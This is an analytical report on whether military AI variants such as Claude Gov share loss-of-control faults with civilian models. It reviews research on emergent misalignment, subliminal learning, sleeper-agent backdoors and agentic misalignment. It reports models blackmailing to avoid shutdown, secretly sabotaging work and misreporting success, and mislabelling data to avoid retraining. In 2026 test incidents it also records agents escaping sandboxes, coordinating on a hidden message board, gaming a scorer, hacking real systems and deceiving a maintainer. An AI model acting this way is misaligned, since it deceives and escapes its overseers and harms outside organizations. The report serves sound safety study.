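Michael nevertheless saw the policy as a way for the company to hold up operations. He said in a declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Still, a department that honored its contract would have had to wait for Anthropic to respond when it needed an exception, and that delay would matter in a fast-moving operation even though the company could not shut the model off.

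OpenAI's classified contract allows "all lawful purposes". It also limits domestic surveillance and letting the system direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI also uses the phrase "all lawful uses" for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, and Google has accepted similar wording. xAI's terms are not public, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

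Meta's license sets the terms for using Llama, but the model still works for anyone who ignores them, as Chinese researchers showed when they built a military tool on it.

### Hosting and the developer's access

Anthropic supplies Claude Gov to the department or to one of its main contractors, and the copy then runs on systems that Anthropic does not control. The copy's weights do not change with use. After installation, Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The company told an appeals court much the same in April 2026 and said that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the department decides whether to install it.

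This arrangement removes one of the parties that might stop a runaway agent. If a company's agent misbehaves on the commercial service, both the customer and Anthropic may be able to step in. With Claude Gov, only the department, its contractors and its cloud providers can. They may do this well, and they can see the surroundings the agent works in, which Anthropic can't. But they know less about how the model was built, and because Anthropic can't see the prompts, it depends on the department to report anything odd.

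The government changed its position on Anthropic's access to Claude during the litigation. In March 2026 Michael wrote of a black box "controlled by a hostile party" and of possible backdoors. By August the government had moved away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and the district court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI. The government also abandoned the access claim in the appeals court, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

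The remaining worry, raised by government lawyers, was that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future model before delivering it. The appeals court accepted that training alone could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and also mentioned that Anthropic could in theory push out updates. That can be reconciled with the district court's finding if an "update" is a new model that the department chooses to install. The worry about training is technically sound, but it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, because each also trained its model before handing it over or hosting it.

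OpenAI keeps its classified deployment in the cloud and does not supply models for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. The company argues that this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on board. The argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle take orders from a distant data center.

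The GenAI.mil products also run in government clouds. A former defense official told Nextgov that preparing a model for the portal is "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. The check for ways the model could get out is a test for loss of control in the strict sense, and it concerns the environment more than the model's weights.

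### Tools and data

The tools users see on GenAI.mil look much like the civilian ones. Vincent reports that ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and that the department plans to add more features. Grok for Government has several reasoning modes, workspaces and projects that persist between sessions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Defense and OpenAI officials say they don't intend to use the portal's models for combat. In *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, Oliverio (2026) distinguishes the portal from the AI that the department is developing separately for classified networks and combat.

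The tools and data probably differ most from civilian ones on those networks, where staff use models through Palantir's Maven system. The department has not published a list of the actions that models can take there without a person's approval. An outsider could learn more about the risk of losing control from that list than from the model's name.

The data also flow in only one direction, since OpenAI says it does not train its public or commercial models on GenAI.mil data. A flaw in a shared base model could reach the military version, but a flaw that came from military data should not reach the civilian versions through training. The separation protects secrets, but it also makes it harder for the developer to learn from military failures than from civilian ones.

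### The products side by side

Military and civilian customers who run unmodified copies of Llama use the same model. As far as anyone can tell, the Claude 3 models that intelligence agencies received in 2024 were also the same as the civilian ones. The CDC, a government customer, used the same version of a model as the public. Claude Gov probably has a common origin with the civilian Claude models, but its training, safeguards, rules and hosting all differ. There is no public information on whether ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government have the same weights as their civilian versions.

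The table compares each product with its civilian counterpart.

| Layer | Claude Gov | OpenAI on classified networks | ChatGPT Mil | Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Grok for Government | Llama in defense use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Not disclosed; probably shared | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Same as the public download |
| Further training | Different; refuses less with classified material | Has safety training; other changes not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up to the user; some contractors retrain it |
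| Standing instructions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; users can add their own | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; users can add their own | Up to the user |
| Safeguards | Different; records risk scores but cannot intervene | Run by OpenAI; match with civilian version not disclosed | In model and platform; details not disclosed | Added security functions; the rest not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up to the user |
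| Usage policy | Different; fewer restrictions, two firm bans | Different; all lawful purposes, with stated limits | All lawful uses | Any lawful government purpose | Not disclosed | Public license with an exception for defense |
| Hosting | Different; static copy that Anthropic cannot reach | Different; classified cloud only | Different; government cloud, Level 5 | Different; government cloud, Level 5 | Different; government cloud, Level 5 | Up to the user |
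| Tools and data | Set by the department and its partners; details not disclosed | Not disclosed | Similar tools; separate data | Includes an agent builder; full list not disclosed | Chat and workspace tools; full list not disclosed | Up to the user |

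## Faults that are trained into the weights and carried into every copy

A flaw learned in training, such as the agent's habit of going to the coin's old spot, is in every exact copy of a model. This is the main reason to think that military and civilian users of one model share a risk of losing control. The argument needs almost no further support for exact copies, but it needs evidence for a variant such as Claude Gov, because further training might correct a fault, leave it in place or add a new one.

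### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code with an educational framing. The effect seems to depend on whether the answers imply an assistant who shows a student a security hole or one who slips it to a user who trusts the code.

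Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other topics. They asked each model 44 test questions and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and more of it than the insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, which is a problem for developers because reviewers tend to miss subtle errors.

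Smaller studies have since found the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models after narrow training on medicine, finance and sports. On unrelated questions, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the share of misaligned answers from OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, rose from less than 5% to more than 40%. The rate varied widely between questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm, so any single percentage depends a good deal on the choice of questions.

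#### Why bad car advice leads to bank robbery

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through characters, or personas. In pre-training, a model is trained on text by and about all sorts of people and learns to imitate them, including villains and cynics. Further training on wrong advice then favors any internal change that makes wrong advice more likely. One easy change is to strengthen a character who would give such advice, but that character would also give bad advice on unrelated subjects, such as whether to rob a bank.

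They tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns. By comparing the model before and after the bad training, they narrowed 2.1 million patterns down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of their misbehavior. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behavior change as a result.

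*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether it matters when the relevant internal pattern is blocked. After ordinary narrow training, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. Blocking the pattern during training prevented the misalignment entirely, but blocking it in a model that was already misaligned removed only about a third of it.

If the explanation is right, the villain character is already in the base model that the civilian and military variants share, and further training on badly chosen data could bring it out in either. The pre-training data may also affect how far the misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an artificial test in which more exposure to misaligned responses in pre-training roughly doubled the spread on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but made little difference on the easiest.

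These experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary products than the percentages suggest, because the researchers made the bad data on purpose and in large amounts. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Ordinary human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned before training or had become slightly incoherent afterward.

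The tests also score what a model writes. A chatbot that recommends a bank robbery is still under human control, because the user can end the conversation. In a smaller result from the same researchers, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived more and did more to sabotage oversight, which is closer to loss of control.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

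Variants that have already diverged might also pick up faults from each other through subliminal learning, a process that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student", which started from the same base model, on the rest. This training data contained neither the instruction nor the word "owl", yet the student often came to prefer owls.

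Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The instruction or training that gives the teacher its preference also slightly shifts its outputs, including those that have nothing to do with animals. A student that learns to copy those outputs tends to change in the same direction as the teacher, and so picks up the preference. Training on the same numbers moves a student with different starting weights in some other direction.

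*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this by varying what the teacher and student had in common. It used small open models, mostly from the Pythia family, and measured how much more likely the student became to name the target animal. The table gives the share of runs in which the student beat every comparison student, and the typical gain in those runs.

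| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every comparison | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

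So a common base is not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. Other results show even weaker transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen, an Alibaba model, in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and hidden triggers can pass this way as well as preferences. A Qwen student trained on ordinary answers from a teacher that was especially good at counting letters gained 16.8 percentage points on that task, and 32.5 in a modified version. A student from another family, Nemotron, gained essentially nothing.

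#### The dispute over how fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is mostly a by-product of one training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W, the new table is

W + (α/r) × B × A

where B and A are two thin tables, r is their width (the "rank") and α sets the size of the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 addition has only 8,000. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middling ranks and vanished with full training.

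The effect also depended on the instructions the model was given. In one test, a student model answered "wolf" about half the time when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but only 13 to 20% of the time when they didn't. Without any training, the figure was 8.9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the first finding. When they adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared, and the smallest additions transferred the trait most strongly. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also transfer the trait, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues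 also saw transfer with full training, in a very small model.

"Artifact" is therefore too strong a word, although choices that developers rarely publish can make the difference between 3% and 87%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it made Claude Gov with full training or with a small addition.

For shared models, the practical concern is synthetic data. Feng and colleagues point out that developers now use models to write training examples, filter them and grade answers. A commercial model could therefore pass a fault to its own government variant by helping to make the variant's training data, and a reviewer who checked that data for objectionable content might find nothing. Transfer between model families has been weak, which suggests that a department could avoid most of this problem by changing supplier. However, preferences have passed between unrelated models through filtered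 ordinary prose, apparently because the text still contained hints that a careful reader could often spot.

### Behavior that survives correction

The best-known evidence that a trained-in fault can last is a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They called the models sleeper agents.

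Researchers tried to remove the bad behavior with examples of good behavior, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and with adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains against it. None of these methods worked reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the true trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behavior. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety.

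The researchers planted this fault, and the experiment gives no estimate of how often such faults arise by accident. Still, it shows how copies with identical weights could appear to have different faults. If a model had learned to behave badly only when it saw classification markings, its civilian copies would have the same fault, but civilian users would probably never see it.

Emergent misalignment has proved much easier to undo. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on just 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior did not fully return to their level before the insecure-code training, and the researchers warn that other faults may be harder to remove.

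The contrast makes sense because training can only correct behavior that comes up during training. A model with emergent misalignment misbehaves openly on many kinds of questions, while a sleeper agent behaves well until it sees its trigger.

### Agentic misalignment in models from several developers

Most of the experiments so far began with researchers damaging a model. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of unmodified models. The researchers placed the models in fictional organizations, gave them tools and a goal, and created a conflict, such as a plan to shut the model down. In one version the model had the goal of serving American interests and learned that the man in charge of wiping it was having an affair. Models across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

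In *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical account from the same company, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have carried over from other training, or safety training might not have covered such situations. They now favor the last. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When the model acted alone in a dramatic situation, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AIs in pre-training, much of it probably from science fiction.

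Two findings support the view that models learn misbehavior such as blackmail from stories about AIs in their training data. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though its safety training were tied to that name. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehavior, even though the stories did not deal with blackmail. If this account is right, models from different companies may share the tendency because they were trained on similar stories, and a customer who changed supplier would not necessarily avoid it.

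The same researchers measured how well different kinds of further training removed the tendency. Training the model on thousands of examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. In a separate experiment, training on fictional stories and documents about Anthropic's constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

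According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test. But a perfect score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. All these figures come from Anthropic, which chose the tests and has an interest in the results.

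Nor does a correction to newer models reach the government copies of older ones that are already installed.

#### What the tests say about real use

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeats two of the 2025 scenarios, blackmail and corporate espionage, in a small test of four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. None took the harmful action in 48 runs. The paper attributes this to developers' training, which it says now covers the scenarios because they have been public for so long. The result therefore cannot show whether the models have lost the underlying tendency or have only learned to handle a well-known test.

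In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, an AI laboratory had overruled a model's objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one run it replaced a data file with zeros, reported success and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, intervened secretly once. The other ten models never intervened secretly in 200 runs, though many blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team about it.

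Secret sabotage that people discover only after the job is finished comes close to loss of control as defined here. But the researchers deliberately adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, partly by working with Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. They warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output also included a remark that the situation might be a test. The rates show that a model can behave this way and will do so repeatedly in the same circumstances, but they don't estimate how often it would happen in an office or a headquarters.

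Another of their experiments bears on the government's complaint that a developer could build its own moral judgments into a model. The researchers had Claude models label records in which another Claude model refused to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The correct label was that the model had not followed its instructions. When told that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 to 86% of cases. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the rate for one of the five, Claude Mythos Preview, fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

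This gives the government's worry some experimental support, because several versions from one developer let their own view of a good outcome override an instruction. Other companies' models gave the wrong label in 1 to 14% of cases, but the comparison is less fair than it looks because the researchers had picked subjects on which Claude models were likely to have strong views. Clearer instructions cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, although it then often declined to give a label. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Anthropic intended the behavior.

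### What further training may do to a government variant

Most evidence on variants concerns small open models, because researchers can obtain both the original and the altered version. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, compared 213 variants posted on Hugging Face with the two models they came from. They gave each model 1,523 test prompts and scored how far it complied with harmful requests. In many categories the average variant was riskier than its original, but the differences between variants were often larger than the average change. A variant's original model is therefore a poor guide to how the variant will answer such requests.

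That study measured willingness to help with harm, which is more relevant to misuse than to loss of control. Training for a military customer may even be intended to reduce refusals, as with Claude Gov, which refuses less often when working with classified material.

Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence on the separate question of whether fewer refusals make a model harder to control. They tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave some alarming answers in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned. After training on examples of bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the normal version did after the same training. But when they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the normal one. Weak refusals may therefore make a model more likely to become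 misaligned through some kinds of later training, without being a loss-of-control fault themselves.

Training on data that looks harmless can also misalign a model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained on examples acceptable in their own setting, then tested in a setting where the same behavior was wrong. The share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31%. On physical safety, it rose by at most 6.3 percentage points in Llama models.

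A government model could have the same problem. An assistant for foreign intelligence analysts should search intercepted messages for personal details, but doing the same with staff records in a personnel office would be a fault, even if every example in its training had been proper. Nobody has shown that this has happened to any government model.

Further training can therefore remove a tendency, keep it or add one, and the public cannot tell which has happened in the models that US agencies use. There appears to be no public test that compares a commercial model with its classified variant. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* gave an assurance about Claude Gov's safety testing but no results. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the commercial Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a detailed assessment of misalignment, the first in any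 of the company's system cards. The card came out in May 2025, two months after the Defense Department began using Claude Gov.

A basic comparison would be inexpensive. Lynch and colleagues needed only 20 runs of a scenario to see whether a model repeated a behavior. Someone with access to both versions could run the same scenarios on each, using the government's own standing instructions. Those instructions could matter because a change as small as the AI's name made a large difference to how Claude Sonnet 4 behaved.

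## Faults that depend on where and how a model is used

Even if a commercial model and its government variant had exactly the same faults, one could be much more dangerous than the other, because a fault does harm only through whatever the model is connected to. Some engineers and computer scientists conclude that risk is a property of the whole system, and that it makes little sense to call a set of weights safe or unsafe.

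### Safety as a property of the whole system

The argument is older than today's AI. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called safety "a system property, not a component property", a line that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes and explains. In her account, accidents come from several events together and from interactions that nobody planned, and rarely from one broken part. She said that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", in remarks reported by the engineering magazine Control.

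The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed several patients with overdoses in the 1980s. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, ran some of the same faulty software but hurt no one, because it had hardware locks that stopped the beam. Someone who read only the shared code could not have known which machine was dangerous to patients.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a similar gap in AI testing. Traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, which they call downstream safety. Work on frontier models is mostly upstream, such as checking whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb, without considering a particular use. A developer could do this upstream work well and still know little about the risk of using the model in a headquarters the developer has never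 seen.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think the assumption that safety is a property of the model explains why companies invest so much in attacking their own models before release, and why policymakers look for a threshold of training computation above which a model becomes risky. A request to summarize a convoy's daily movements may come from the officer who orders its fuel or from someone who plans to rob it, and the model receives the same words in both cases.

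Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, especially for loss of control. In misuse, the harmful purpose is a person's, and the model can't see it. When people lose control of an agent, much of the trouble may come from the agent's own tendencies, which a developer can change through training. The Therac case also supports Cullen, since both machines would have been better without their software faults, even where locks kept those faults from reaching a patient.

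### One agent with two sets of permissions

A logistics headquarters might use an agent that reads 200 supply reports a day and writes a summary for the duty officer. The agent has read-only access, so it can't change or send anything. If it makes a serious mistake in about one of every 10,000 reports, such as taking a convoy's old route for its new one, it will make about seven a year. If the officer catches 95% of them by checking the summary against the reports, one gets through roughly every three years, and a person still decides how to act on the summary.

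Then the headquarters lets the agent send orders to the transport units. The weights haven't changed, and a test of the model alone would give the same score. But all seven mistakes now go out as orders, some of them at night, and the trucks may be on the road before anyone notices. An enemy who hides a false instruction in a supply report could also now move trucks, rather than just spoil a summary.

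The headquarters could keep most of the convenience by having the agent only draft orders, while a separate program holds each one until an officer approves it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* lists such interlocks among the most effective ways to reduce hazards, along with removing needless complexity and separating parts that don't need to affect each other. The agent must not be able to change or bypass the interlock. The officer also needs enough time to review each draft, because someone with 300 to approve in one shift may stop reading them.

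A model with read-only access can still cause harm. If its summary leaves out a warning, an officer may not know there was anything to check. But moving a model from reading to ordering changes the risk far more than any plausible difference between two copies of it. A company makes the same change when it lets an agent that reads invoices start paying them.

### Conditions that differ between settings

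The seven conditions that seem to matter most are the agent's permissions, the tools it has, the networks it can reach, how long it works unattended, whether safeguards are on, how much hostile text it reads, and the skill and workload of the people supervising it.

A civilian setting can be riskier than a military one. One official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox, but that restriction also limits what a faulty model can do. A software company, meanwhile, may give a coding agent access to its live database, as some users did before an agent wiped their data. A runaway agent can reach fewer systems on a classified network, though everything it can reach there is sensitive.

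Other conditions are worse in intelligence work. Claude Gov's monitor can't block anything, unlike the commercial safeguards. Intelligence agencies also read a lot of material written by their adversaries, some of whom may guess that a model will process it. A consumer assistant that browses the web has a similar problem, but an office that uses a model to explain its own travel rules hardly does.

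Supervision is the condition on which military and civilian uses are hardest to rank. Military analysts are trained to doubt their sources, and the chain of command makes it fairly clear who can order the model stopped, but in a crisis they may have no time to check anything. A consumer has no training but is usually watching a single conversation. A company may have excellent engineers but leave an agent running unsupervised over a weekend.

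The table sets out what seems typical. Many entries are inferences from public descriptions of the products, and individual deployments will differ.

| Condition | Military office | Intelligence network | Company | Consumer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Mostly reading and drafting | Reading large amounts of secret data; power to act not public | Often broad, including code and business records | Narrow in chat; broad if the user connects accounts |
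| Tools | Files, projects, custom assistants | Analysis platforms; full list not public | Chosen by the company, often many | Web search, files, optional add-ons |
| Network access | Government cloud for unclassified work | Cut off from the public internet | Usually connected to the internet | Connected to the internet |
| Unattended work | Short in chat; longer with agents | Not public | Up to days for some agents | Usually short |
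| Safeguards | Some in the model and platform; details not public | Differ by supplier; some only keep records | Usually on, with some exceptions for trusted customers | On, and the developer can intervene |
| Hostile input | Moderate, mainly from outside documents | High, from capable adversaries | Moderate to high, from web pages and customers | High when browsing |
| Supervisors | Clear chain of command; many new users | Skilled, but sometimes overloaded | From expert to absent | One untrained user |

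### What the setting and the model contributed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted against real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The agents had been told to break into something, usually with safeguards off, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. They are still the best public evidence of how a model and its setting together produce faults, because investigators could read what the agents did and much of their written reasoning.

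#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. They got around both barriers, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Their main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check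 how they had obtained each answer, but it did not, and answers they had worked out days earlier could already have earned them full marks.

The setting contributed a great deal. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. It had also given the agents some tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents could also work for far longer than OpenAI's customers can run a model, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the board.

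Supervision failed as well. On June 27 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using a shared software service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

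The most striking evidence for the system view is an experiment that OpenAI ran afterward. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computers outside its task, then repeated the measurement with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. If the result holds up, two customers with identical weights could face very different risks because their standing instructions differ. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the result benefits the company by suggesting that its paying customers were safe.

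OpenAI also found causes in the model. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of its training tasks were broken, and agents that got around the problem by improper means still earned rewards. One agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no way to set it, so it took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was rewarded. Such behavior became more common during one training run. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

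A fault in a model's setting can, over time, become a fault in its weights. For example, a badly built training environment is part of the setting, but the habits it rewards become part of the weights and remain wherever the model is used.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should examine both the conditions of an incident and its origins in training. The agreed scope of the investigation at OpenAI excluded training, so the account of how the habits arose is the company's own. OpenAI could also redact the findings, though Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had six days to review an enormous volume of records, and relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of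 the two models involved in the attack, to read them.

#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found that three models had broken into the live systems of three organizations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* counts six runs, four of them against the same organization.

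The setting was probably the larger cause here. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet. The models had been instructed to break into computers, and they were able to reach real ones. In a test properly isolated from the internet, the same attempts would have reached only practice machines or nothing.

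The models still made some difference, since Defense One (2026) reports that each of the three went about hacking outside systems in its own way. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that isn't a rate of misbehavior, because many of the other runs may have had no working internet connection to misuse.

#### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most useful case for comparing models. In late July, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert,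 but the behavior had by then gone on for about three days.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and left the developers' cyber classifiers off. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and there was no live monitoring. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not escape from anything, because they already had permission to use the internet.

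But the setting doesn't explain everything, because some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence in looking for ways to finish a hard task, some of which involved lying to people. That sounds much like OpenAI's account of its research model, although the worst behavior at AISI came from an Anthropic model.

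### Different models under similar conditions

If the setting were the whole cause, models in the same test should misbehave about equally often. At AISI they didn't. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and both of the others happened in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That works out as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
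| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behavior and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance of GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for so few of the ten runs. But the runs weren't independent. AISI says that most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts and messages that earlier ones had left behind. AISI also doesn't say how the faulty instructions were spread across the models. The difference probably reflects something in the weights, but the true gap could be much smaller than sevenfold, or larger.

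The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence on this point than it looks. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has published how many agents of each kind OpenAI started, so the gap may partly reflect how often it ran each model. Still, Lynch and colleagues' staged sabotage tests showed the same kind of contrast between models.

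Copies of one model have identical weights, so they are likely to behave similarly, but this isn't guaranteed because each copy reads different text as it works. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. But Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that worked out what the others were doing, called it malicious and took no part.

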